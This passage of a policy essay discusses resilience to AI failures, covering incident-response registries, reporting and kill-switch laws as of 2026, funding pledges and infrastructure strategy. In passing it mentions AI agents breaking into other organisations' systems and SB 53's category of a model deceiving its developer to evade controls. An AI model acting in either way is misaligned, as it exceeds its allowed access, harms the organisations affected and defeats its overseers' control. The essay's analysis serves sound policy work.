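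Secrecy is harder to deal with. An attacker could use a plan that lists six hours as the time a company needs to disconnect its servers, and governments and companies may not want rivals to learn their weaknesses. Mengesha would make the scenarios widely available but restrict the plans to the authority and the organisations that need them. This protects the plans but also prevents outside researchers from noticing poor ones.

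Nobody could enforce the registry worldwide at present. Mengesha proposes starting within one country, between allies such as the United States and Britain, or in a single sector, with procedures that others can join later. The smallest useful version needs only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular drills. It would be cheap and probably worthwhile even without bonds. However, organisations might treat a filed plan as proof that they are ready, or the companies might persuade the panel to leave out the most awkward scenarios.

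### What the law requires as of December 2026

AI laws already impose some duties to report failures and a few to prepare for them. The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly the most capable ones) and for high-risk uses such as recruitment. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of frontier models, and their main duties fall on the largest companies. *AI Guardrails Are the New Black* (Hunter, 2026), an article for a company that analyses corporate filings, summarises the Illinois duties.

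| Law | Incident reports | Plans and safety measures | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Test the model, reduce its risks and protect it from theft | No annual audit, but the code calls for outside evaluation in many cases |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Within 15 days, or 10 after a death and two after serious disruption to critical infrastructure | Manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight | An outside body has to assess some systems before sale |
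| California, SB 53 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Publish a safety framework that covers the response to critical incidents | None required, but the framework has to cover the use of outside assessors |
| New York, RAISE Act | Within 72 hours | Publish a safety framework similar to California's | None required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Required | Adopt safety measures | Every year |

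Only some of these duties apply so far. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet either.

Most duties in the table concern prevention. Developers test models, reduce risks and protect the weights to make incidents less likely, and auditors mainly check that developers do this work. Incident reports are part of the response, but they go to public authorities, which may be unable to contain a failure. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to notify an organisation its agent has broken into, although that organisation has the most urgent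 need to know. In the Medicare case, a duty to notify victims would have mattered more to the Australian government than a report to a regulator in California.

Reporting duties also depend on what counts as an incident. SB 53 covers unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if this leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, with no known injuries and modest lasting damage, might not fit any of these categories. A state that wants to learn from near misses would need a wider definition.

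California requires large developers to publish how they will identify and respond to critical incidents. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework breaks the law, which makes its promises somewhat more credible. But the fine is at most $1 million per violation, far less than the $50 million in lost sales in the earlier example. The law also sets no maximum time for containing an incident and doesn't require drills. A developer may therefore find it easier to comply with a vague plan than with a precise one.

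The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems will put more weight on response. A provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules will have to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. After a serious incident, the provider will have to investigate without delay and tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. If the system presents a serious enough risk, an organisation using it will have to suspend use and inform the provider. These duties resemble the work of a good response team, but they won't apply to most of the agents that companies use for ordinary office work.

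### Kill switches, the White House accord and Congress

The laws California and New York have enacted so far don't go as far as the EU's on shutdown. Article 14 will require high-risk systems in the EU to have a stop button or something similar, and the Commission can already require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Hunter reports that Newsom signed an executive order in September 2026 to explore requiring a "kill switch" on AI models.

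When OpenAI's alarm went off on 27 June, staff could have stopped the tests but decided not to. A kill-switch law would therefore have to specify who must be able to stop a model, how quickly, and on what evidence. It would not work for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. The controls, auditors and committees may make failures less likely or expose poor management, but they don't fund incident response.

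Congress may do more after the November 2026 elections. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, sees signs of very broad support for requiring companies to report incidents to Congress, protecting whistleblowers and mandating kill switches. He is forecasting what members might support and does not name specific bills.

Congress has the votes to pass some legislation, but probably not against the president's wishes. Wiblin expects Democrats to have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Congress could also attach AI measures to bills that the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill.

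Wiblin thinks the next shocking incident could make politicians far more willing to act, and wants people to draft good laws before it happens. Those drafts would give response capacity to legislators, who would otherwise have to choose between measures in the days or weeks after a disaster, with an angry public watching.

Some current proposals would strengthen the organisations that AI-enabled attacks are likely to hit. In November, the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. It calls for better basic security and AI-assisted defences for operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The coalition is an industry group, and its report draws on four discussions with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and cybersecurity.

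*AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (Keith, 2026) describes a December event where technology and policy experts also urged AI developers and infrastructure providers to cooperate more. The panel included people from OpenAI and Comcast. Mengesha's registry would give such companies something specific to cooperate on, since each would have to say what it needs from the other in a crisis.

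### Who is paying for resilience

The largest pledge comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit organisation that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to AI resilience and health research together, though some people quote the figure as if it were all for resilience. *Resilience in the age of AI*, in which Zaremba sets out the resilience programme he leads, gives no separate figure for resilience. The foundation set no time frame when it made the pledge, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

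The spending so far is much smaller. In March 2026 the foundation promised to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on all its programmes, including health and jobs. Zaremba later wrote that it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, which is about 0.5% of the $25 billion. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation gave away $7.6 million in total in 2024, so the resilience grants alone would be about 17 times that amount.

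Zaremba's programme covers four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Much of this is prevention or research. Model safety includes work to make models follow human intentions, and the biological programme aims partly to keep dangerous materials from attackers. The response work includes early outbreak detection, protective equipment and medical treatments. In cybersecurity, Zaremba wants to help organisations that can't afford to adopt AI-assisted defences quickly. This is a sensible priority because large companies can pay for their own security, and the market is least likely to serve organisations that can't.

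The foundation has a conflict of interest. It plans to support independent institutions that evaluate AI models, but its wealth comes mainly from its stake in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion after the company's 2025 restructuring. An evaluator that depends on this money may hesitate to publish a finding that would hurt OpenAI. Long grants that give the foundation no right to approve results would reduce the problem, as would money from other sources.

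OpenAI separately committed US$1 billion to cyberdefence in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company will provide AI tools, training and technical help to operators of essential services, starting in the United States. If much of the $1 billion is access to OpenAI's own products, the commitment will cost the company less than giving cash would. It may still be valuable to a water utility that has no security team but has staff who can use the tools.

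Governments have spent modest sums on resilience to AI specifically. According to Bengio and colleagues, the UK's AISI awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 for projects that protect societal systems, from a total of up to £4 million. That would fund 20 projects at the maximum amount.

AISI is also working with RAND Europe on a way to monitor how AI affects critical infrastructure. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* says that regulators and operators have little information about where companies use AI or how dependent they are on it. The project looks mainly at energy and water, with some work on food and telecommunications. The aim is to measure how much a sector uses AI, what could make that use fragile, and how prepared operators are to manage a failure. For example, two water companies might use the same software, but only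 one might still have staff who can run the pumps without it.

Bengio and colleagues describe known investments in resilience as small compared with investment in AI. OpenAI and its partners plan to spend $500 billion over four years on Stargate, a data centre project, an average of $125 billion a year. The foundation's $130 million in resilience grants is about a thousandth of that yearly average. The comparison leaves out ordinary spending on backup power, hospital staff and computer security, which also helps people cope with AI failures. Nobody knows the right ratio, but a difference this large makes it unlikely that developers already pay for all the preparation their products require.

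Governments can encourage more investment without paying for all of it. The options that Bengio and colleagues list include tax credits, liability, insurance, and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a useful product if somebody develops it.

### Whether resilience shifts the cost to the public

Some people may suspect that developers favour resilience because others will pay for it. A company earns money from a powerful agent, while hospitals, banks and taxpayers pay for the backups and emergency teams that deal with its failures. Bengio and colleagues say that developers currently bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create. Kapoor and Narayanan counted the lack of costs to AI companies as an advantage of resilience.

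Zaremba's article gives this suspicion some support. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought the benefits of AI depended mainly on solving technical alignment, and that the organisation now considers alignment only one part of what society needs. He compares AI to fire and electricity, which became safer as people built fire departments and wrote electrical codes. A developer could use that comparison to argue that society should adjust to its product.

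Much response capacity has to exist outside the AI companies. OpenAI can't keep paper records for a hospital or train a water company's staff to work the valves by hand. The hospital and the water company would also need these fallbacks against criminals with open-weight models and against failures unrelated to AI. If they waited for developers to accept responsibility, their patients and customers would be worse off.

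But a hospital can build the capacity without paying for all of it. Zaremba's examples are paid for in different ways. Taxpayers usually fund the fire department, and makers of electrical goods pay laboratories to test their products. The United States built its oil spill fund largely through a tax on each barrel of oil. A similar levy of 1% of revenue on an AI company that takes in $20 billion a year would raise $200 million a year for hospitals and small utilities, more than the first round of the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants.

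A flat levy, like a flat insurance premium, would give developers no reason to prevent incidents. A government could charge more to companies with worse records, or combine the levy with liability for harm. Without some such arrangement, the suspicion about cost-shifting is largely justified, though it doesn't justify leaving a hospital unprepared.

### Infrastructure and national strategy

Resilience is easiest to add to infrastructure before operators come to depend on AI. This is the main argument of *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper on US critical infrastructure. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the resulting cyber threats ever since. The paper warns that utilities are repeating this pattern with AI, and that a failure could cut off power or water.

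Data centres in turn depend on electricity, water and telecommunications. Suppose a power company uses an AI system in a distant data centre to balance its grid. A local power failure could shut down the data centre, and the company would lose the system just when it was needed to restore power. The company can avoid this by keeping a simpler control system on its own site, but only if its engineers still know how to use it. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace some of the people who could otherwise step in.

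They recommend that federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies start now to apply established practices for introducing risky technology, before changes become too difficult or expensive. They think the current boom in AI investment can cover the cost of extra resilience. That is plausible for a new project. For example, a water company might pay $50,000 to include manual controls in a new plant, but $1 million to add them five years later and retrain its staff (these figures are invented). Companies racing to build may still object to any requirement that delays them, even if they can afford it.

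In *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (March 2026), the American research organisation RAND argued that policymakers should make resilience the central aim of national AI policy because experts disagree so much about where the technology is heading. The paper contrasts this with a wait-and-see approach, which leaves institutions no better able to withstand a shock.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, July 2026), also from RAND, argues that resilience could help a country compete. It starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in complicated systems whose parts affect each other quickly, some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices are. Jackson expects AI agents to cause such accidents regularly. He therefore argues that a country should judge its AI strategy by its net benefit after losses from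 accidents, misuse and disruption.

An invented example shows how a slower country could come out ahead. Country A adopts advanced AI two years before Country B, and each gains $100 billion a year from it. Accidents cost Country A $40 billion a year, but Country B is better prepared and loses only $20 billion. Eight years after Country A's adoption, each country has a net gain of $480 billion, and Country B leads from then on. If the early start gave Country A an advantage that kept growing, for instance because its AI systems helped to build better ones, Country B might never catch up. Jackson's argument is also about futures between great abundance and catastrophe, so it offers little help with a harm that ends the competition.

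Jackson sets out options for individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and every level of government. He draws on civil defence and on preparations for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, both of which involved ordinary people and local officials as well as national agencies. For AI, too, he thinks much of the advantage will come from how people use the technology and what surrounds it, rather than from how developers build the models.

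If Jackson is right, the incentive problem is smaller than Mengesha suggests, because a company that recovers quickly keeps more of its profits. An online shop has good reason to limit its own wrong refunds, but much less reason to spend money on stopping its agent from damaging other people's systems. Jackson thinks resilience becomes more important as harm spreads more easily between organisations, but in those cases more of the benefit goes to others. Companies will therefore have the least incentive to build resilience where countries need it most, and governments will have to make up the shortfall through rules or money.

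Governments will have to build response capacity without much evidence about what works, since many of the measures are at an early stage or haven't been systematically evaluated, according to Bengio and colleagues. It is also unclear which risks are most likely, so it's hard to tell which measures to buy. A government could address part of this problem by funding trials along with the measures. It might, for example, fund response teams at 20 of 40 similar hospitals, run the same surprise drill at all 40, and compare how long hospitals with and without teams take to contain the failure before paying for teams at the other 20.
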